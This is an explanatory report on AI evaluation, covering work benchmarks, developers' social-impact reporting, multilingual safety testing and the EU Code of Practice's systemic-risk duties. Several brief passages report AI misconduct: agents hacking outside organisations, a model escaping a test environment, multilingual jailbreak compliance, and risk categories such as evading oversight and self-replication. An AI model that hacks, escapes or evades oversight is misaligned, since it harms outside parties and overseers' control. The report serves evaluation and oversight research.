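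To choose GDPval's tasks, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, of which 220 are public. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list and find the relevant health standards online. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

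Experts score GDPval by comparing the model's work with a human professional's and picking the better one or calling a tie. The usual score is the share of wins and ties. In February 2026 the best score was 74 percent, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 set a new record in April. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists that model's score as 84.9 percent, but it also lists a release date for the model that is wrong by almost four months, so the score needs confirmation. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, do not include GDPval.

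A win rate, like the pass rates on Harvey's legal benchmark, doesn't show how serious the mistakes were. GDPval also has only 30 tasks per occupation, so a score of 74 percent for one occupation has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. GDPval can show that models have become good at producing a wide range of office documents, but not whether they are good enough for a particular occupation, such as property management.

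OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business use of the company's most capable models grew faster in the kinds of department where GDPval scores had improved more. For GPT-5.6, the correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This correlation accounts for about 12 percent of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

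### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that clients had paid for. It has 240 projects in 23 freelance fields. O*NET also has 23 job families, but the match is a coincidence. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, Scale AI reports, but a few long ones raise the average to 29 hours and $600.

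The agent gets the client's brief and files, such as photographs of a pair of earbuds to turn into a 3D model and five short animations. Human judges then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they think a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. The judges must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean heavily towards design, video, architecture and audio. Wang and colleagues had only nine of the projects to sort into job families, so the real coverage may exceed the five families they found.

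The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the first figure published for Fable 5 was 16.1 percent and covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run.

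Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Better conditions alone didn't get models far, since Claude Opus 4.5 had several of these improvements and scored only 4 percent.

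The benchmark is expensive because people have to do the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model the picture was supposed to show was crude.

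GPT-5.5 therefore held the record on GDPval, where at least 74 percent of a model's work had matched or beaten a professional's, but did acceptable work on only about one freelance project in 16. Both benchmarks test paid, digital work, but they differ in the length of the work and the kind of file the client wants, which is enough to produce very different results.

### Does coding ability carry over?

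Developers can defend the focus on programming by arguing that an agent that codes well can do much other digital work, because code can fill in a spreadsheet, edit a video or draw a floor plan. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for it. Its newest agents run in Claude Code and Codex, two products made for programmers, with a tool the Center for AI Safety added for operating other programs by screenshot and mouse click. These agents did better on design and video work than any before them. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would also do better on APEX-Agents with a coding product than with the 79 special-purpose tools the benchmark gives them.

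The evidence from different benchmarks is mixed. OpenAI published results for five models on two coding tests and on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 53.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 50.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 53.4% | 26.9% |
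| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 47.5% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 53.5% | 17.4% |

The coding benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether coding ability carries over to office work. Terminal-Bench ranks the models in almost the same order as AutomationBench, but Claude Fable 5 came first on FrontierCode and last on AutomationBench. Five models are too few to settle the question, and even identical rankings wouldn't show that coding ability was the cause, because developers train their models on coding and office work at the same time. OpenAI credits "targeted training for professional environments" for part of Astra's improvement at work tasks, which suggests that it didn't expect coding practice to be enough.

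Fable 5 solved 95 percent of SWE-bench Verified but failed five out of six freelance projects. The freelance projects are probably much longer, so the gap may partly reflect length rather than the kind of work. But length can't explain all of it, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. This differs from coding, where longer tasks are usually harder for models. Models still can't do some quick freelance jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finish others that take a person hours.

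A model can also do well in other fields without leading in programming. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark that spans 11 fields from chip design to law, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call the model "bad at software engineering" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Coding ability seems to help where code can produce the whole result, and less where someone has to look at or listen to it. Even if coding ability carried over strongly to other work, that would be a better reason to train models on code than to test them mainly on code. The only way to find out whether it carries over to an architect's work is to test models on that work. If the results then closely tracked coding scores for several generations of models, evaluators could drop some of those tests, as the HELM team dropped measures that had tracked accuracy.

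### Whether employment is the right weight

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) rejects matching benchmarks to the workforce. It predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models are worth their high price. The paper therefore considers it a mistake to choose tasks by share of economic output or from O*NET, and it leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent on the benchmark's 206 tasks at launch.

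Weighting by expected revenue is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but less so for finding out whether AI systems work where people use them. An insurance office can buy the same model as a chip designer, and may have fewer people able to spot its mistakes. Expected revenue also has to be forecast, while employment is already measured. Neither revenue nor employment measures the harm a failure would do, which could be large in a poorly paid job such as caring for the elderly.

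A third option is to ask workers what they want from AI. Stanford's SALT Lab did this for WORKBank, a database based on O*NET. It contains answers from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks, and ratings from 52 AI experts. These are opinions about what agents can and should do, so they can't replace a test, but they could help decide which missing tests to write first.

### Physical and interpersonal work

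Only two of the 43 benchmarks concern physical work: Behavior-1K, with 50 simulated activities, and FieldWorkArena, with 440 tasks. Wang and colleagues looked for more but found that most robotics benchmarks test basic movements such as grasping and pushing, which don't correspond to any occupation's tasks. Others give the robot a picture of the goal instead of written instructions, so GPT-5 couldn't sort them in the same way. Where instructions exist, they tend to be as simple as "pick up trash". Wang and colleagues therefore treat their findings about physical work with caution. Physical jobs may have more tests than the count suggests, but those tests provide little evidence about whether a robot could do a cleaner's whole shift.

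The lack of testing for work with other people is harder to excuse, because much of that work takes place by phone, email or video call, where a software agent could take part. Most occupations involve such work, but Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks barely cover the O*NET category "interacting with others". Two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, are mainly about social situations. In Sotopia, language models play characters with different goals, so the model being tested usually talks to another model, which may be as unrealistic as the simulated patients in the British study of medical chatbots.

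The paper's measure of digital work also hides this gap. A Claude model labelled every task in an occupation as either digital or physical, with no third label for dealing with people. Neither label fits well when a manager has to tell an employee about a redundancy or persuade a supplier to wait for payment. Some of the 88 percent of management work counted as digital may be of this kind, and an agent could write excellent reports without being able to do it.

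In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent has no client to consult. Brand and Burnham point out that it gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas a freelancer would normally ask the client what they had in mind and show them a draft. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but these three benchmarks don't test that skill.

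## Social impacts: what developers report and what outsiders test

Benchmarks for paid work measure whether a system can do a job, while social-impact evaluations look for effects that a client would not see in the finished work. For example, a model may describe some groups of people in demeaning ways, repeat private data from its training, or use a great deal of electricity. Outsiders with access to the model can test for the first two, but they usually need figures from the developer to measure electricity use.

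### The tests that existed in 2023

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 200 safety evaluations that had been applied to generative AI systems by mid-December 2023. The Google DeepMind team defined safety broadly enough to include stereotyping and environmental damage.

Most of the evaluations tested only text. Four tested audio, although convincing speech and music generators already existed, and none tested video. A speech generator may sound better in some dialects because its training recordings probably contain more of them, but the team found no tool to check this. A tester can run a text test on a transcript of the speech, but the transcript loses the tone of voice and can't reveal that the model has imitated a real person's voice.

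The evaluations also clustered around a few risks. Ninety-five dealt with toxic language and the misrepresentation of groups, and 23 percent of those measured whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women. This is partly because developers reuse old tests. Winogender and Winobias, for example, first tested whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use them to measure bias, but a model can do well on both and still stereotype people by religion, age or disability.

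Few evaluations involved people, unlike the later British study of medical chatbots. In an earlier version of the collection, which Google DeepMind (2023) described, 85.6 percent of evaluations covered the model alone, 9.1 percent covered people interacting with it, and 5.3 percent covered effects on society.

These counts are three years old and cover only publications in English. The gap for images and sound has since narrowed. *MMDT* (2025) introduced a platform that tests multimodal models (those that handle more than one kind of input or output) for safety, fairness and privacy, among other things. At least one later benchmark includes harmful combinations of sound and video.

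### What developers publish with a new model

Rauh and colleagues counted the tests that existed but did not check whether anyone had run them on a particular model and published the results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) counted published results. They read 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and the other 20 contain developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

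The team scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A report that doesn't mention bias gets 0, and one that says only "we check for bias" gets 1. A report that gives a score on a named benchmark gets 2. To get 3, the report has to explain the test well enough for readers to understand or repeat it. For environmental and financial costs, the team gave 1 point if a report named the hardware or the amount of computation, because outsiders can estimate costs from these.

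| Dimension | Developers' release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (such as hate speech) | 93 of 186 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Disparate performance (working worse for some groups) | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 15 (8%) | 0 |

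The last column counts each model separately, so a paper that tests five models for bias adds five results. Data and moderation labor refers to the working conditions of the people who label training data and filter out harmful material. Only 8.06 percent of the release reports mention it.

Overall, developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Google's release reports averaged 1.30, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. xAI scored 0 on every dimension for all three of its models in the sample. The scoring was fairly consistent, with two people agreeing exactly on 85.4 percent of the 390 items they both scored.

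### Why 0.77 against 2.64 is not a fair comparison

Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a topic, and kept only peer-reviewed work. A paper found by searching for evaluations of bias nearly always evaluates bias, and peer reviewers expect it to explain how, so it is very unlikely to score 0. A developer's report that doesn't mention privacy scores 0 on that topic, but if no outsider has tested a model for privacy, the data contain no third-party entry to score.

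These zeros greatly lower the average for release reports. Each of the 186 release reports has seven scores, and 873 of the 1,302 scores are zeros. The paper's quarterly figures give an average of about 0.56 for the release reports alone. The published 0.77 appears to include results that developers added later, which average about 2. Those later results, like the third-party papers, are in the data only because somebody published them. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, so lack of reporting accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.56 and 2.64. Much of the rest could come from comparing a whole paper about bias with a few paragraphs on bias in a long report about a new model.

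The paper also reports a regression that controls for the developer, its country and the year. On six dimensions, the odds of a higher score are 9 to 106 times lower for developers than for third parties. The text says the difference holds on all seven dimensions, but there were no third-party results for labor. The regression doesn't solve the problem, because it also lacks the tests that outsiders never ran.

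A fairer method would be to list the models and check, for each dimension, whether anyone has published a result. This would show gaps in third-party testing too. The sample has 101 third-party results on sensitive content for Anthropic's models but none on environmental costs, where Anthropic's own reports also score 0. On labor, developers' reports have 8 percent coverage and third parties have none.

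Reuel and colleagues scored how much a source reports and acknowledge that they did not judge the quality of the tests. A full account of a narrow test of gender and jobs could earn a 3, while a developer that ran a hundred careful tests and published none of them would get a 0. One interviewee from a company said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic", yet release reports from these two developers average only 1.29 and 1.33 on that dimension. If the interviewee is right, the scores understate how much testing is done.

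A zero could also mean that no testing took place. A developer could make this clear by stating that it had not done an evaluation, but the team found no report that did. By contrast, the makers of 218 AI medical devices stated in the FDA's public summaries that they had done no clinical study, a disclosure that is more useful to a buyer than silence.

### The fall in environmental reporting

The comparison over time is more reliable than the comparison between developers and outsiders because the team scored all release reports by the same rule. The table gives yearly averages of the paper's quarterly scores.

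| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Labor | All seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Some of the fall may come from a change in who releases models, since universities and non-profits report more on environmental costs than companies do. But Reuel and colleagues also found that individual developers had begun to disclose less. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

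Several reporting scores rebounded between the second and third quarters of 2025: bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and privacy from 0 to 0.64. Labor stayed at 0. The bias score was the highest since early 2023, but only 11 models came out that quarter, so four reports with full marks would be enough to produce it. The abstract's claim that reporting on bias is declining is therefore less secure than its same claim about environmental costs, for which the score fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18.

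Other counts support the environmental finding. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10 percent in 2022 and then fell sharply. The paper also weighted disclosure by use, with data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many models. Of OpenRouter's 20 most used models in May 2025, one had direct figures and three others had enough technical information for an outside estimate. Those four models accounted for 16 percent of the text processed, and the one with direct figures accounted for 2 percent. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public, so the shares could be quite different for people who use ChatGPT or Gemini.

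Some companies no longer disclose information they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed its model's energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index scores companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team had changed the list and added new companies. Still, the scores of all six companies whose changes it gives fell, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral).

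Developers that do report publish different figures. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta gives emissions for training its Llama models, while Google gives energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps but not for training. Microsoft doesn't separate AI from its other cloud services. The figures also depend on the method, as Meta's figure for Llama 3.3 is 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if calculated from the local electricity supply, and effectively zero if it counts the renewable power Meta buys. Nobody can tell from these figures whether Llama or Gemini does more damage.

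### Facts that only developers have

An outsider can test a model for bias by sending it a few thousand prompts and comparing the answers. But they can't use prompts to find out how much electricity the training took, where the training data came from, or what a company paid the people who labelled it. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on data origins, moderation labor, costs and infrastructure.

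Outsiders can estimate a model's emissions if they know something about the hardware and the amount of computation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) tested such a method on 292 models with published training emissions, and about 74 percent of its estimates were within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to rank two similar ones. The method may also do worse on models whose developers publish nothing, which are the ones that need estimates. Of more than two million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, fewer than 0.2 percent disclose any environmental footprint. That count gives a student's experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users, so it is a poor guide to disclosure among the models people use most.

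Labor is harder to estimate from outside. A journalist can interview data labellers but would not learn how many people worked on a particular model. The third-party sample would also leave out such an investigation, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. The zero in the table therefore doesn't mean that nobody has looked into data labellers' working conditions.

Some developers may have nothing to report. When asked directly for the 2024 edition of the transparency index, several companies replied that they had not used human labor to create training data. Each company had to submit a report for that edition, and on average companies made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 items, so at least some information had been missing because nobody had asked for it.

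When developers do publish results, they sometimes do so long after customers have chosen a model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results came out a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out six to eighteen months after release.

### What interviewees said about the silence

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said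 that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

An academic who develops evaluations said toxic language gets more attention because companies see it as a risk to their reputation. An interviewee at a start-up added that it is easier to define and measure than other social impacts. Others said that non-profits lack the staff to evaluate social impacts, and that some companies that rent out computing power "will not tell you the zip code of their data center", which a developer needs to calculate emissions from electricity use.

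The researchers think environmental reporting fell because priorities changed, since developers had shown in earlier years that they could do it. They attribute the lack of reporting on privacy and labor to a lack of reliable methods. For labor, this is only partly convincing. Measuring the psychological effects of moderating violent content is difficult, but a developer needs no new method to publish how many people it hired, in which countries and at what hourly rate. If a contractor hired them, the developer would have to ask the contractor.

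Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these motives is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and the interview guide called for showing the charts of falling scores before asking for an explanation. People who have just seen a decline will probably come up with a reason for it. The remarks are still useful evidence that some silence is deliberate, because they don't flatter the speakers' employers.

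### Coverage by language

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in another language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites research in which models gave unsafe answers much more often when a malicious prompt was in a language with little digital text to train on. Most safety tests would not detect this. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Researchers also neglect languages with plenty of text. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found a significant and growing gap between English and other languages.

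The broadest recent count covers only multilingual tests. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. That is about 3 percent of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, though a far larger share of speakers. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task. The 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. Only about 25 pairings of a dataset with a language test safety or toxicity, nearly all in well-resourced languages.

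The paper reports that 48 of 219 languages appear in only one dataset, and gives this as 37 percent in one place and 36 percent in others. But 48 of 219 is 22 percent, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. Either way, a substantial minority of the languages each depend on one dataset, and if a model has seen that dataset in training, no other test can reveal it.

Translation from English produced 56 percent of the pairings, and 36 percent came from native speakers' own material. Translated tests can miss local harms. For example, a stereotype test written in the United States and translated into Hindi may cover American ethnic groups but not caste. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material, because researchers there and elsewhere built several collections from scratch for African languages. Europe and East Asia depend most on translation, so a region with more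 tests doesn't necessarily have better ones.

Limited language coverage makes the other gaps in testing worse. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) found that most multilingual benchmarks combining images and text cover 4 to 30 languages, mainly well-resourced ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counted 56 medical benchmarks, of which 45 include English and 17 include Chinese. Arabic, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi each appear in only a few.

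Language models could write and grade tests in many more languages at little cost, but their grading is not yet reliable enough to replace people. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared automated grades with those of human experts. The grades differed materially in several languages, most of all in Telugu and Japanese. Japanese has a great deal of digital text, so more training data alone may not fix the problem. Testers will need speakers of each language to check at least a sample of the grades.

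## Severe risks: European rules against public benchmarks

Some AI failures could harm many people at once, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The European Union has published a list of such risks for developers to assess, and a team led from Sapienza University of Rome compared it with the questions in six benchmarks. They found many factual questions and almost none about the most dangerous abilities. That gap is real, but more than half of the questions they counted aren't from tests that developers report, and they left out the tests developers run for these dangers.

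### What the Code asks developers to do

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to assessing four risks.

| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
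| CBRN | The model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model helps with large, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must finish this assessment before the model goes on the market and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

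The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour. Developers also have to get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, which testers call elicitation. If a criminal group could give the model hacking tools or retrain it, the testers should do the same. A test that only asks the finished chatbot questions would not meet this requirement.

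The Code still accepts question sets and benchmarks, along with red-teaming, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. A developer can also skip some of its other duties if a new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks than an older model already judged safe, and nothing else suggests a greater risk.

Developers send the results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Outsiders don't automatically see these reports, so they can't calculate how much of the Code's list a company has covered.

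### A voluntary code and a binding law

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code itself states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

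The duties in the Act have been binding since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also demand access to a model to run its own evaluations, or ask the developer to withdraw it, but it prefers to start with technical discussions.

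Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. AI agents from the two companies had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says it is legally unsettled whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

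Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results. The Commission has the legal power to verify them and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, but to check a developer's biology tests it would also need staff who can run them.

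### How Bench-2-CoP sorted 194,955 questions

An appendix to the Code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that could create systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used this as its reference list, with 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The final Code adds capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights and splits one of the paper's propensities in two, which brings the totals to 14 and 10.

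The team chose five benchmarks from the documentation of five large developers. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, BBQ tests social bias, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA and Big Bench Hard test reasoning. The team also added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. People labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched theirs best out of three models, labelled all 194,955.

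| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
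| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

A question can have several labels, so the shares for hallucination and reliability can't be added together. The shares are averages that weight every benchmark equally, so TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as BBQ, with 58,492. The hallucination label was given to 93 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA and 7 percent of those in BBQ.

The zeros are believable because nobody designed these six benchmarks to test such things. The check against human labels adds little support, because a random sample of 597 questions would be unlikely to include any of the five about autonomy and so can't show how well Gemini recognises rare topics. Gemini may have missed a few questions about evading oversight, but probably not hundreds.

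The large numbers are more doubtful. Any factual question can produce a wrong answer, and Gemini often counted such questions as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the MMLU questions test hallucination only incidentally. A model that gets a historical date wrong may not know it, which is different from inventing a source.

The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look entirely wrong. Of its 2,500 questions, Gemini put 1,852 under hallucination, 1,855 under reliability, and 1,852 under a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. The near-identical counts suggest that it gave the same three labels to the same questions by default. A hard mathematics question doesn't test for harmful use, though Prandi and colleagues praise the exam as the only benchmark that meaningfully does.

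The team calculated the paper's figures for the Code's four main risks from these labels. It decided which capabilities and propensities belong to each risk, then added up the questions with those labels.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of corpus | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
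| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 (autonomy or self-reasoning) |

Manipulation reaches 88.2 percent only because the team counted hallucination and bias as parts of it. Most of the questions counted under loss of control concern misalignment with human intentions, and according to the paper, these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The six benchmarks therefore cover all four risks poorly, even manipulation.

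### The training questions in MMLU

Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, far more than the test contains. The dataset's documentation lists 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions and 285 worked examples, 15,858 in all. It also lists 99,842 "auxiliary" training questions taken from older collections of school reading and science questions, which bring the total to exactly 115,700.

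About 86 percent of the supposed MMLU questions are thus training material that is not used in the scores developers report. They make up 51 percent of the whole corpus. The next table shows the results without them. Nobody has published separate labels for the 15,858 remaining MMLU questions, so the table gives the full range for each label, from none of these questions having it to all of them having it.

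| | As published | Without the training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the corpus | 194,955 | 95,113 |
| MMLU's share of the corpus | 59% | 17% |
| Hallucination, share of all questions | 55% | 19–36% |
| Bias, share of all questions | 29% | at least 57% |
| Hallucination, average of the six benchmarks | 61.6% | 49–65.5% |

(The paper gives two slightly different totals for each label. This table uses the ones that come with a breakdown by benchmark.)

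The headline figure of 61.6 percent still roughly holds, since MMLU is only one of the six benchmarks in the average, but the raw counts do not. Bias becomes the most common label however the real MMLU questions are labelled, because BBQ is so large. Most of the "104,640 questions on hallucination" are school exercises. Categories that had no questions, such as self-replication, still have none after questions are removed from the corpus.

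### What the six benchmarks leave out

The team excluded coding benchmarks such as HumanEval because it judged them to have little direct relevance to safety. This is debatable, since a model needs to program well to automate AI research or find flaws in software. Still, a coding score is indirect evidence at best, so including them would have raised the count without closing the gap in coverage.

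A more important omission is the tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The paper lists them among the benchmarks that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but they are not in the corpus. The reason given for leaving out coding tests doesn't apply to them. Perhaps the questions weren't available, since publishing detailed questions about dangerous biology would carry its own risks. If so, a count of public questions will always be low for topics where secrecy makes sense.

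Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also run specialised and often confidential evaluations, but argue that tests outside a standard public framework can't be used to hold anyone to account. They conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own. The Code never states that they are sufficient. It also lists capabilities and propensities as possible sources of risk to consider, so a developer doesn't need a benchmark for each one.

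Developers publish some of their hazard tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's rules on elicitation with what eight developers reported for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. The reported practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and several attempts at each task in CBRN tests. A count based on MMLU would not include these tests or practices.

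### What companies promise to test

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent; Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

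Nine of the 12 companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, usually some combination of the Code's four. Only Google DeepMind covers all four areas the reviewers looked for. OpenAI divides the risk from autonomous models into smaller parts, including autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards, and has committed to tracking both. Bench-2-CoP found no questions on their close equivalents, self-replication and evading oversight.

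Few companies explain why they leave a risk out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent on this. OpenAI and Meta list conditions that a risk must meet, such as being plausible and measurable, but don't show which condition the excluded risks fail. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because, it says, research on them is immature and lacks developed methods. That makes sense for a company with a small budget to spend, but if every company reasoned this way, the methods would stay undeveloped. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in a 2024 essay on the "evals gap" that important decisions already require more and better evaluations than exist.

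No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. The Code calls for open-ended testing to find such risks, so signatories will have to do more than they promised in their frameworks.

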